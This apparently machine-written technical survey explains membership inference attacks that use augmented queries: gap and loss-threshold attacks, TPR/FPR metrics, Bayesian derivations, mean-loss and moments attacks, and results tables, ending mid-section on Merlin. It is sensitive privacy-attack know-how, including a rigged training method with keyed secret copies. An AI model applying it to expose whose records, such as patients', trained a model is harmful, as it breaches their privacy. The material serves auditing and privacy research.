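# Membership inference with augmented queries: telling whether an example was in the training data from a model's answers to altered copies of it

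## What membership inference is, and what an augmented query is

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out, from a trained model's behaviour, whether a particular example was in its training data. The attacker already has the example, which might be a photograph, a paragraph of text or a patient's blood test. Researchers call the model under attack the target model, an example from its training data a member, and any other example a non-member.

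The usual example is medical. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point to an existing model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Blood values alone do not show whether a person has cancer, but someone who can establish that those values were in this model's training data learns that the person is a cancer patient. In the Technical University of Munich press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Moritz Knolle, the study's first author, describes a hypothetical case in which the patient applies for supplemental insurance years after recovering. The insurer has obtained the information through a third party, and the patient pays a higher premium without ever learning why. Membership might reveal nothing of interest if the training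 data came from the general population.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, doubt that membership inference often reveals a diagnosis. They argue that unless a training set covers a whole population, several people may share the details the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being the person in the data. If the set does cover everyone, membership is no secret. They add that the attacker can learn the confidential fact only if the records matching the target agree on it. The argument about deniability is strong for coarse records such as age, sex and postcode, but much weaker for a chest radiograph, which hardly anyone else's will match. If everyone in the training set has the same disease, the matching records always agree on the diagnosis.

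### The game, and what the attacker can see

Researchers usually describe the attack as a game. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines its version as follows.

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains the model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example from the training set; on tails, the challenger draws one afresh from the same population.
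3. The attacker receives the example with its correct label, along with access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker also knows the population and the size of the training set. Neither depends on the coin, so any success rate above 50% has to come from the model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same game and treats it as a choice between two worlds. In one, the developer trained on a dataset that includes the example, and in the other, on a dataset without it. The attacker judges which world produced the model.

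Real attacks can depart from the game's set-up. When Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest-radiograph models, the members came from one hospital's collection and the non-members from another's. They warn that their results are not directly comparable with those from the standard set-up, and some of the measured success could reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With label-only access, the attacker sees just the predicted class, such as "pneumonia". With score access, the attacker sees the model's confidence for each class, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. *LeakBoost* (2026) calls both of these black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, where the attacker also has the model's parameters, internal activations and gradients (how its output shifts as the input changes). White-box attacks typically get a stronger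 signal, but few outsiders have the access they require. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) reports that many commercial language-model services do not return even scores, which is one reason to study label-only attacks. These attacks can be used on any classifier the attacker can query, because a classifier that returns confidences also returns a label. Attacks that use altered copies of an example need only labels or scores.

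### Overfitting and the two simplest attacks

Training improves a model's answers on its training examples by lowering the loss, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of its confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a confidence of 0.10 gives about 2.3. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on fresh data from the same population, and the difference in accuracy between the two is the train–test gap.

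In the loss-threshold attack, the attacker queries the model on the example, computes the loss from the returned confidence, and calls the example a member if the loss is below some threshold. This takes one query and needs access to the model's confidence scores.

An attacker who sees only labels can still use a cruder rule: call every correctly classified example a member and every misclassified one a non-member. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack, because the train–test gap fixes its accuracy. The rule is right about a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, which happens at the rate of the training accuracy. It is right about a non-member whenever the model gets it wrong, which happens at the rate of one minus the test accuracy. With equal numbers of each, the average is

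accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

The gap attack therefore has an accuracy of 1/2 + 0.20/2 = 60% against a model with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy. Yeom and colleagues proved the same relation for their game, in which the attacker's advantage (twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one) equals the gap.

The gap attack is the baseline for judging any more sophisticated method, and in much of the literature that baseline is high. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 61 pairings of a published attack with a dataset. Of the 37 that had enough information to tell, 27 used a target model with a gap above ten points, so the gap attack alone would exceed 55% accuracy on those models.

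Overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but it is not required. Yeom and colleagues show this with a rigged training algorithm. For every training example, it adds some versions scrambled with a secret key and gives each a label that also depends on the key. The finished model performs almost as well on ordinary inputs as a normally trained one. Whoever holds the key can scramble a suspect example in the same way, query the model with the result and check whether it returns the expected label. Yeom and colleagues trained deep image networks this way and recovered membership with very little loss in the networks' accuracy. Nobody would train this way innocently, but the construction shows that a query can reveal an example's membership without being the example itself.

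### Augmentation, in training and in attack

Augmentation is a training technique in which the developer trains the network on each example and on randomly altered versions of it, all with the same label. This provides more varied training examples from a limited collection, so the network overfits less. Common alterations for images are mirror flips, shifts by a few pixels, crops, small rotations and cutout, which blanks out a random patch. Text can be reworded by swapping in synonyms or by translating a sentence into another language and back. Knolle and colleagues trained their chest-radiograph models with random flips, shifts and rotations, their skin-image models with only flips and shifts, and their heart-tracing models without augmentation.

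An augmented copy is an example altered without changing its meaning. How much it can be altered depends on the task. In digit recognition, for example, a handwritten 6 can be tilted by ten degrees and still be a 6, but turning it upside down makes it a 9.

An attacker who holds an example can also make such copies, using ordinary image software, and send them to the model. Each copy sent is an augmented query, and k is the number of augmented copies queried per example. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, working with labels alone, used two recipes. In the first, the attacker rotates the image by the same small angle in each direction, which gives k = 2. In the second, the attacker shifts it by a total of d pixels in every possible combination of horizontal and vertical movement, which gives k = 4d. In both cases the attacker also queries the original, so d = 1 takes five queries and gives the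 attacker five right-or-wrong answers instead of one. An attacker with score access gets a score for each copy. For the models they had trained with augmentation, Knolle and colleagues queried 16 augmented copies of each record and averaged the confidences.

The attacker expects a model to answer more accurately or more consistently on altered copies of a training example than on copies of a non-member, because training on an example also shapes the model's answers to inputs close to it. Testing these copies takes more queries, which costs money and may attract notice. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) limits queries by ranking the candidate examples beforehand and querying only those on which an attack is likely to work well.

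The attacker also has to decide how good the target's answers must be for an example to count as a member of the training data. To set this threshold, the attacker often trains a shadow model to imitate the target. The attacker knows which examples the shadow model was trained on, so they can compare its answers on members and non-members.

### Measuring an attack

The usual measures are all based on the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the tested examples are members, so random guessing scores 50%.

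Most attacks give each example a score, and the attacker can change the threshold to label more or fewer of them members. AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. TPR at a fixed FPR measures performance at one strict threshold, such as the share of members the attacker identifies while wrongly labelling only 0.1% of non-members as members. Precision is the share of examples labelled members that are members.

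These measures can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose an attacker runs the gap attack on the model above, which has 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack correctly labels all 1,000 members, but it also labels as members the 800 non-members that the model classifies correctly. It correctly labels the other 200 as non-members, so its accuracy is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. But only 1,000 of the 1,800 examples it labels as members really are members, and the attacker can't tell which, so each of those labels has a 56% chance of being right. The attacker can be confident only about the 200 examples labeled as non-members, which doesn't help someone trying to show that a given patient was in the data.

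Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and kept 25,000 others as non-members. The model had 92% test accuracy and a gap of 8 points between training and test accuracy, so the gap attack would be 54% accurate. The loss-threshold attack was 60% accurate. Yet it was right for only 48% of the pictures with the lowest 1% of losses, where its predictions of membership should be most reliable. It correctly labeled all of the pictures with the highest 1% of losses as non-members. Its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%.

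Carlini and colleagues also make a general argument against averages. Suppose one attacker identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but the first seriously breaches some people's privacy while the second is of no practical use. They therefore recommend reporting TPR at very low FPRs, and much later work does so.

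Precision depends on something that the other measures leave out, namely how common members are among the examples tested. If p is the share of members, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Jebreel and colleagues apply this to the shadow-model attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper. On a dataset of shopping records, the attack identifies 4.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Its precision is 97.6% when half the tested examples are members and 82% when 10% are. By the same formula, it would be about 29% if 1% were members, and an attacker testing a large population could easily face a share that low.

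Results at a strict FPR are still averages over examples. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 target models per dataset on random subsets of the patients, so that each record was a member for some models and a non-member for others. They then computed an AUC for each record, which is the probability that a model trained on it gives a higher confidence than a model trained without it. This per-record AUC was close to 1 for a small subset of patients, while the ordinary AUC across all records stayed near chance.

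### The same tests in other hands

Auditors run these attacks as well. A developer knows which examples went into training, so it can attack its own model and check the guesses. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at Meta that runs membership inference and other privacy attacks on a model to assess its risk. European regulators are also interested, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies only to personal data, and a developer may claim that a trained model contains none. Slides from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) list testing for resistance to membership inference among the evidence relevant to such a claim. In *PANAME* (2025), the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced an 18-month project to build a common software library for such tests.

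A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe from membership inference, since a stronger attack may succeed. A guarantee has to come from the training method. The best-known such method is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can change the result by more than a set amount, controlled by a parameter ε. Yeom and colleagues proved that it limits the attacker's advantage to e^ε − 1. This caps balanced accuracy at about 55% for ε = 0.1, but for ε = 1 the cap is above 100%, so this bound no longer limits the attack.

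Data owners, by contrast, want the test to succeed. *Membership Inference Test* (Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2026) develops models that judge whether given images were in the training data of an object-recognition system. A balanced accuracy of 60% is of little use to someone who wants to accuse a developer of using their pictures. They need a low false positive rate (FPR) and a defensible estimate of the prior probability that the developer used the pictures.

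## Why a model answers differently on altered copies of its training examples

Augmented queries can reveal membership only if a model responds differently to altered copies of its training examples than to altered copies of other examples. This can happen for two reasons. If the developer trained with augmentation, the training data included altered copies of each member, and the model fits them for the same reason it fits the originals. If the developer trained only on the originals, the training examples may still lie further from the model's decision boundary, where its predicted class changes, so a small alteration is less likely to change the answer.

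Choquette-Choo and colleagues appeal to both reasons, but each suggests a different way to choose the alterations. If the model has fitted altered copies of its training examples, the attacker should imitate the developer's alterations as closely as possible. If the model's answers depend instead on how far an example is from the decision boundary, any small disturbance should work, including random noise.

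### When training included the copies

A developer who trains with augmentation looks for the parameters θ that make this total as small as possible:

total loss = sum over all members d, and over all copies d′ of d, of ℓ(θ, d′)

Here ℓ(θ, d′) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the copy d′. The original photograph contributes to the total only as one of the copies, and only if the developer included it.

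So the attacker can look for a train–test gap on the copies as well as on the original. On the earlier model with 80% test accuracy, the gap attack accuses 80% of non-members. If this model also classifies every copy of every member correctly, an attacker who requires correct answers on all five of five copies still catches every member but accuses fewer non-members. If the model classified each copy of a non-member correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of non-members would pass. In practice the errors are correlated, because a picture that is easy to classify is usually still easy after a small shift, so the share that passes should be between 33% and 80%.

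Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, turned this intuition into mathematics. They start from the order of events in training. The developer takes an example, makes copies of it and fits the model to the copies. The original influences the model only through its copies, so the three form a Markov chain (a sequence in which each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it). Write m = 1 if the example d is a member and m = 0 if it is not, and let H stand for entropy, which measures how uncertain someone remains about m. Then

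H(m | θ, copies) = H(m | θ, copies, d) ≤ H(m | θ, d).

The equality holds because the original adds no information for someone who already has the copies, and the inequality holds because extra information cannot increase entropy. So an attacker who knows the copies is never worse off than one who knows only the original.

However, the attacker might not be any better off. If the alterations are fixed, such as mirroring each picture, anyone who has the picture can make the same copies, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. The inequality can be strict only if the developer altered the examples at random and the attacker has those exact copies. Real attackers seldom have them, so they make new copies using the same kinds of alteration and hope that the model answers similarly on them.

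### From Bayes' rule to a sum of losses

The best possible guess is the probability that the example is a member, given the model and the copies. Yu and colleagues' first theorem gives a formula for it. Suppose for the moment that the attacker knows everything about the other examples, including which of them are members. Let A be the probability that training produces exactly the parameters θ if it includes the copies of d, and let B be the same probability if it leaves them out. (Parameters are continuous, so these are strictly probability densities.) If p is the share of members among the examples tested, Bayes' rule gives

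P(member | θ, copies) = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B).

Dividing the top and bottom by pA gives the form in which Yu and colleagues state the result:

P(member | θ, copies) = σ( log(A/B) + log(p/(1 − p)) ),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. If training on the example makes these parameters three times as likely, A/B is 3. With p = 50% the example is then a member with probability 75%, but with p = 10% the probability is only 25%.

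A real attacker doesn't know which other examples are members, so the theorem averages this expression over the possibilities. The theorem is very general because it makes no assumption about the form of A and B. But it doesn't give a usable attack, because nobody can compute the probability that training a neural network produces a particular set of parameters.

To get a recipe, Yu and colleagues assume that training produces parameters θ with probability proportional to

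exp(−total loss / γ).

Training is more likely to end at parameters with a lower total loss, and the temperature γ controls how much more likely they are. When γ is close to zero, training almost always ends at the lowest loss available, and the result becomes more random as γ grows.

Now let S(θ) be the sum of the losses on the copies of d, and R(θ) the total loss on the copies of all the other members. Leaving d out of training gives a total of R, and including it gives R + S. Therefore

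B = exp(−R(θ)/γ) / Z₀ and A = exp(−R(θ)/γ) × exp(−S(θ)/γ) / Z₁,

where Z₀ and Z₁ are the constants that make each set of probabilities add up to one. When A is divided by B, everything about the other examples cancels except the ratio of these constants. That ratio, Z₁/Z₀, is the average of exp(−S/γ) over all the models that training might have produced without d. Calling minus its logarithm τ, we get

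log(A/B) = τ − S(θ)/γ.

The core of Yu and colleagues' second theorem is that the attacker needs only S from the target model, the sum of its losses on the k copies. Since S is k times the average loss, ranking an example's possible results by the sum or by the average gives the same order.

The other quantity, τ, is the typical size of the losses on these copies under models that never trained on them, and it differs from one example to the next. Suppose γ = 1 and p = 50%, and the target's losses on the copies of a photograph add up to 0.5. If τ is 2, models that never trained on the photograph usually have much higher losses, and the probability of membership is σ(1.5), or 82%. If τ is 0.6, those models do almost as well as the target, and the probability is σ(0.1), or 52%. Yu and colleagues' practical attack nevertheless compares the average loss of every example with a single threshold,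 which in effect treats all examples as equally difficult.

### How much the assumption carries

The exponential formula comes from Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), who used it in *White-box vs Black-box* to derive a similar result for a single query of the original. With γ = 1, it describes exact Bayesian inference, in which the parameters are drawn at random from the distribution that the data imply. Because θ enters the formula only through the loss, they concluded that an attacker with white-box access has no advantage over one who sees only the loss. Yu and colleagues justify the assumption by citing similar models elsewhere in machine learning and the intuition that training tends to produce parameters with a low loss. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) recovers the 2019 result as a special case of a more general rule, with the temperature absorbed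 into the loss.

This assumption is strong and doesn't describe how developers usually train neural networks. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) explains that it fits a procedure that adds carefully scaled random noise at every step while shrinking the step size towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters on one small batch of examples at a time, takes a finite number of steps, and their size doesn't shrink to zero. The paper derives the best membership score for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. This score includes the loss, but also terms that depend on how far the example would push the parameters and whether it would push them in the same direction as the rest of the training data. Computing these terms requires access to the parameters.

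The extra terms made a large difference in one test. On a network trained on 80,000 customers' purchase records, a threshold on the loss had an AUC of 0.531, barely above chance, while the full score reached 0.703. However, the full score also requires the attacker to know every other training example, and it did far worse without that knowledge, so Suri and colleagues present it as a tool for auditors. Their derivation also assumes, among other things, that removing one example leaves the shape of the loss around the final parameters unchanged.

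For an attacker who can only send queries, this weakens the second theorem without replacing it. The Markov-chain argument and the first theorem still hold because neither depends on the exponential formula. But the attacker no longer has a guarantee that the sum of the copies' losses captures everything relevant in them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and their attack using other statistics of the losses did slightly better than one using the average alone.

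### When the model never saw the copies

None of this applies to a developer who trains only on the original examples. The argument for that case is geometric, and it is exact for logistic regression, a simple classifier. With two classes, logistic regression gives an input x the score w·x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Its confidence in the positive class is σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero, where the confidence is 50%.

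The quickest way from x to the boundary is to move straight against the direction of w. Moving a distance r that way lowers the score by r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For an input that the model places in the positive class, the score therefore reaches zero at

r = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence)/‖w‖,

where σ⁻¹ turns a confidence back into a score. As ‖w‖ is the same for every input, a higher confidence always means a greater distance. If ‖w‖ is 2, an input with 73% confidence is 0.5 from the boundary, and one with 95% confidence is 1.5 from it. An attacker who sees only labels but can measure the distance has lost nothing compared with one who sees the confidence.

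Altered copies of x give a rough measurement of its distance r from the decision boundary. If we add random noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of x, the score of a linear model with weights w varies with standard deviation s‖w‖. The model then still gives the right answer with probability Φ(r/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share of noisy copies that the model classifies correctly therefore rises with r.

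Members tend to be farther from the boundary, and so get more confident answers, because training lowers the loss on them, which for this classifier means pushing them away from the boundary on the correct side. In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) proved a sharper result for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that training has reached a certain kind of margin-maximising solution, towards which gradient training is known to tend in such networks, and that the inputs have so many dimensions and the training set is so small that any two examples are nearly at right angles. Under these conditions, every training example gets an output of the same size, called the margin, and a fresh example almost always gets a much smaller one. This is because the network's output is a weighted sum of the input's overlaps with the training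 examples, and a training example overlaps fully with itself, while a fresh example overlaps very little with any of them.

The theorem's conditions are far from practice, but the effect also appeared under milder ones. A network was trained on 20 points from two overlapping clusters and tested on 5,000 fresh points. The theory would call for about 400 dimensions, yet nearly all the fresh points fell below the margin at 100 dimensions, and about 80% did at 20. The network still classified at least 85% of the fresh points correctly, so a point can be classified correctly and still be recognizable as new. The theorem doesn't cover altered copies, but by the same reasoning, a copy that overlaps heavily with a training example should share much of its raised output.

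A deep network has no single weight vector w, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues rely on earlier work suggesting that a linear function closely approximates a deep network near the data. Close to one input, the difference between the scores of the top two classes then behaves like w·x + b, and the distance to the boundary is roughly that difference divided by the local slope. The slope varies between inputs, so two pictures with the same confidence can lie at different distances from the boundary. Distance therefore follows confidence only loosely when an attacker compares examples. Choquette-Choo and colleagues treat this link between confidence and distance as a thesis, which they test with their label-only attacks.

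### Where the sign fails

The noise formula shows why the size of the alteration matters. The table applies it to the two inputs above, which lie 0.5 and 1.5 from the boundary.

| Noise (s) | Right answers at distance 0.5 | Right answers at distance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 69% | 93% |
| 5 | 54% | 62% |
| 50 | 50.4% | 51.2% |

With very little noise, the model gets every copy right, and with a lot of noise, it guesses on copies of both training and non-training examples. Noise separates the two only when its size is comparable to their distances from the decision boundary. The same is true of rotations and shifts. Turning a photograph by a tenth of a degree changes almost nothing, while turning it too far leads to a wrong answer whether or not the photograph was in the training set. The useful range depends on the model and the data, so attackers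 usually have to find it on shadow models.

Small alterations cause another problem for attackers who use copies as a control group. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) estimates what a text's loss would be if it were not a member by averaging the losses of slightly reworded versions, which it assumes were not in the training data. An actual loss well below that estimate suggests membership. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that if the model has memorised the example, its loss on a very similar copy also falls, which shrinks the difference the attacker is looking for. Copies therefore need to be more distant for examples that a model memorises easily, and can be closer for examples it hardly memorises. The attacker has to choose the distance without knowing whether the example is a member.

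Easy non-members are the more serious problem. Any good model gives confident, correct answers on a clear photograph of a common object and on its altered copies. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang et al., 2020) describes a network trained on purchase records that had 100% training accuracy and 71% test accuracy. Of 10,000 non-members, about 960 had a computed loss of exactly zero. No threshold on the loss could bring the FPR below about 10%, because no member could have a lower loss.

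*Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) likewise reports that most non-members get losses as small as those of members. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) looked separately at correctly classified images. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence on these images was 99.1% for members and 98.0% for non-members, and an attack based on the confidences was right 51.8% of the time. Some non-members also lie far from the decision boundary, and *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) attributes the failure of distance-based attacks at low false-positive rates to ignoring such differences between examples.

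A low loss on the copies is evidence of membership only to the extent that models trained without the example would have done worse, which is what τ expresses in the theorems. Sablayrolles and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the average of some data. An example's difficulty grows with its distance from the true average, and a threshold that takes this into account separates members from non-members better than a single threshold. But in their test on a small image network, setting a threshold for each image raised the attack's accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.6%. They thought the variety of the training images made each threshold hard to estimate.

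Answers to altered copies can also fail to identify a member. If a model has failed to fit a training example, its answers on altered copies of that example are as poor as on copies of an example that was not in the training data.

### A low average has a theory, a small spread does not

By Yu and colleagues' second theorem, the probability that an example is a member depends on the sum of the model's losses on the altered copies, not on how much those losses vary. For example, if one model's losses on four copies are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another's are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, both sums are 0.4, so the example is equally likely to be a member in both cases. The theorem therefore doesn't support attacks that treat steady answers as a sign of membership, on the grounds that a model should respond more evenly to copies of an example it was trained on.

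A small spread in the losses on altered copies may work in practice as a sign of membership because it often comes with a low average loss. Losses cannot be negative, so if k losses have an average of a, their standard deviation cannot exceed a√(k − 1). A low average therefore keeps the spread small, but the spread can also be small when the average is high, because a model can be about equally wrong on every copy of a non-member.

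There is some direct evidence that the loss is steadier around training examples. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) measured how sharply the loss bends around individual examples during training. When training continued well into overfitting, this curvature fell for training examples and kept rising for validation examples. At that stage, a disturbance of a given size should change the loss less around a training example than around a validation example.

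Jayaraman and colleagues start from nearly the opposite intuition, arguing that overfitting leaves a member close to a local minimum of the loss, so moving away in any direction tends to raise the loss. Around a non-member, the loss should be equally likely to rise or fall. Their Merlin attack adds slight random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. On the purchase records, with equal numbers of members and non-members, its strictest threshold had a precision of about 93%, against 73% at best for a threshold on the loss, but it caught only around 0.1% of the members. They also found it useful to exclude records with an extremely low loss, which include many non-members that are easy to classify.

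The two findings are compatible, because Merlin measures the direction of the change and curvature measures its size. But they mean that an attacker has to know whether "steady" refers to the label or the loss, since a member's label can stay the same under every alteration while its loss rises each time. If the developer also trained on the copies, their losses will have fallen along with the original's, which should reduce the rise that Merlin counts.

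For diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them, a spread term does follow from a derivation. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) works out what a perfect denoiser for a given finite training set would compute, and shows that the denoiser's error on a candidate image splits exactly into two parts. The first is the distance between the denoiser's reconstruction and the candidate. The second is how widely the training images that contribute to the reconstruction are spread, which an attacker can estimate from the denoiser's responses to slightly disturbed inputs. The second part helps identify a non-member that sits in a dense cluster of training images, because the reconstruction may land close to the non-member by coincidence while the contributing images remain scattered. The split is exact only for the idealised denoiser, which trained networks approximate, and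 it does not carry over to classifiers.

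## Attacks that read confidence scores on augmented copies

An attacker with score access can turn altered copies of an example into a guess about membership in four steps.

1. Make k augmented copies, preferably with the kinds of alteration the developer used in training.
2. Send each copy to the target model and compute its loss from the confidence in the correct class.
3. Reduce the k losses to one number, such as their mean, or to a short list of numbers.
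4. Compare the number with a threshold, or pass the list to a small classifier that outputs "member" or "non-member".

The attacker sets the threshold, or trains the classifier, on examples whose membership they already know, usually from a shadow model. Published attacks differ mostly in the third step.

An invented example shows why that step matters. Suppose the attacker queries four copies of each of three photographs and gets these losses.

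| Photograph (invented) | Losses on the four copies | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Non-member | 0.01, 0.40, 0.03, 0.90 | 0.335 | 0.36 |
| Easy non-member | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.004 |

The non-member has a lower loss than the member on the first copy, so an attacker who queried only that copy would rank them in the wrong order. Using all four copies corrects the mistake. The model is 99% confident on one copy of the non-member but only 41% confident on another, and the mean and standard deviation of the non-member's losses are far higher than the member's.

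Both measures fail on the easy non-member. It might be a clear picture of an aeroplane against a blue sky, which any competent model recognises however the attacker shifts it. Its mean and spread are both lower than the member's, so any threshold that accepts the member also accepts the easy non-member. More copies would not help, because the model would do well on those too.

### The mean loss, and a network that failed

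Yu and colleagues proved that, under an idealised account of training, the sum of the losses on the copies is all the attacker needs from the target model. They therefore tested an attack that calls an example a member if its mean loss falls below a threshold. They plotted the losses of ResNet110, a 110-layer image network they had trained on CIFAR-10 with ten copies of each picture. The losses of members and non-members overlapped heavily on one random copy, but much less when averaged over all the copies.

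Real training does not follow the idealised account exactly, so taking the mean of the losses might discard useful information. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to tell members from non-members, with the list of k raw losses as its input. On every target model trained with augmentation, the network did worse than the mean, even though its input was enough to compute the mean.

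The order of the losses carries no information, because the copies come from random alterations. But an ordinary neural network attaches a separate weight to each position in the list, so reordering the same losses can change its answer. For example, a unit with weights 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 computes −0.24 when the non-member's losses arrive in the order 0.01, 0.40, 0.03, 0.90, and about 1.10 when they arrive in the order 0.90, 0.40, 0.03, 0.01. A network could in principle learn to ignore order, but ten losses have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and Yu and colleagues had 400 examples to train it on.

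Their repair was to give the network only quantities that do not depend on order, a property called permutation invariance. The mean has this property, and so do the higher moments of the losses, which are the averages of their squares, cubes and so on. For each order i, Yu and colleagues computed

v_i = (average of the i-th powers of the k losses)^(1/i).

The first moment v₁ is the mean. Taking the i-th root keeps every v_i on the same scale as the losses. Without it, the tenth moment of losses around 0.03 would be about 10⁻¹⁵, too small for a network to use. For the invented member, the first three values are 0.030, 0.032 and 0.035. For the non-member they are 0.335, 0.493 and 0.583, and they rise towards the largest loss, 0.90, as i grows. The first two values give the variance, which is v₂² − v₁². For quantities confined to a fixed range, the full series of moments determines the distribution,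 so a network that receives enough of them is missing only the order of the losses.

### Results of the mean and moments attacks

Yu and colleagues trained their target models with up to six kinds of alteration: flips, crops, rotations, shifts, shears and cutout. They used the same k for training and the attack. The table gives each attack's balanced accuracy. "Single loss" is the best result from any one copy or from the original image. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, an answer counts as correct for test accuracy if the right class is among the model's top five.

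| Target model, data | Copies per image in training | Test accuracy | Single loss | Network on raw losses | Mean loss | Network on moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | none | 59.7% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 64.6% | 82.2% | 85.7% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | none | 84.9% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.7% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 67.1% |
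| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | none | 89.7% | 62.9% | 62.8% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 10 | 93.9% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

Averaging the loss over augmented copies, instead of using a single loss, raises attack accuracy by 5.6 to 8.1 points on every model trained with augmentation. On the wide ResNet, it reaches 70.1%, a large improvement on the gap attack, which could not exceed 52.4% even if training accuracy were perfect.

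Yu and colleagues also queried ten random copies per image on models trained without augmentation, where the copies added at most 0.2 points. The earlier geometric argument, that members lie further from the decision boundary, still holds for these models, since the mean over the copies reached 62.8% on the wide ResNet. But the copies seem to carry the same information as one well-chosen query. They gave extra signal only when the developer had trained on copies.

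Using the moments adds 0.8 to 1.3 points over using the mean, though most of the improvement still comes from averaging. Each test has 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members, so the sampling error on a single figure is around 0.65 points. One such gain would be weak evidence, but the moments did better than the mean on all four models trained with augmentation.

These figures are for an unusually well-informed attacker. Yu and colleagues trained the moments network on 200 known members and 200 known non-members of the target model itself, and tuned the threshold for the mean on examples of known membership. An auditor has such examples, but an outsider would have to prepare the attack on a shadow model and might do worse. In Yu and colleagues' notation, the attacker also queries the same copies the developer trained on. An outsider who has to draw fresh copies would probably do somewhat worse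 for that reason too.

Every attack became less successful as k grew, but the attacks that used all the copies still did better than those that used a single loss. Yu and colleagues use differential privacy to explain why a single loss is weaker. If training limits the combined influence of an example and all its copies to ε, one copy among k has an influence of roughly ε/k. With ε = 1 and equal numbers of members and non-members, the probability of membership is at most σ(1), or 73%, for an attacker who uses the whole set, and σ(0.1), or 52.5%, for one who uses one copy out of ten. These upper limits do not predict what an attack will achieve, but they suggest that a single query understates the leak more as the developer adds copies.

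An attack can also have good balanced accuracy but identify few members at a low false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues tested extra copies at a strict false-positive rate, on a CIFAR-10 model trained with flips and shifts. With rescaled confidences and one threshold for all images, the loss attack identified 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same as guessing. Querying the augmented copies as well left the result at 0.1%. Extra copies helped only when they also used shadow models to judge each image by its own standard. This is consistent with the easy non-member in the invented example, because averaging reduces the effect of chance in a single copy but does not correct for images that are easy for every model.

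### Counting how often the loss rises

The mean-loss attack tests for low losses on altered copies that the developer may have used in training. The Merlin attack, which Jayaraman and colleagues published in 2020, doesn't depend on the developer having used such copies. It counts how often adding random noise to a record raises its loss, because a training example should be near a local minimum of the loss.

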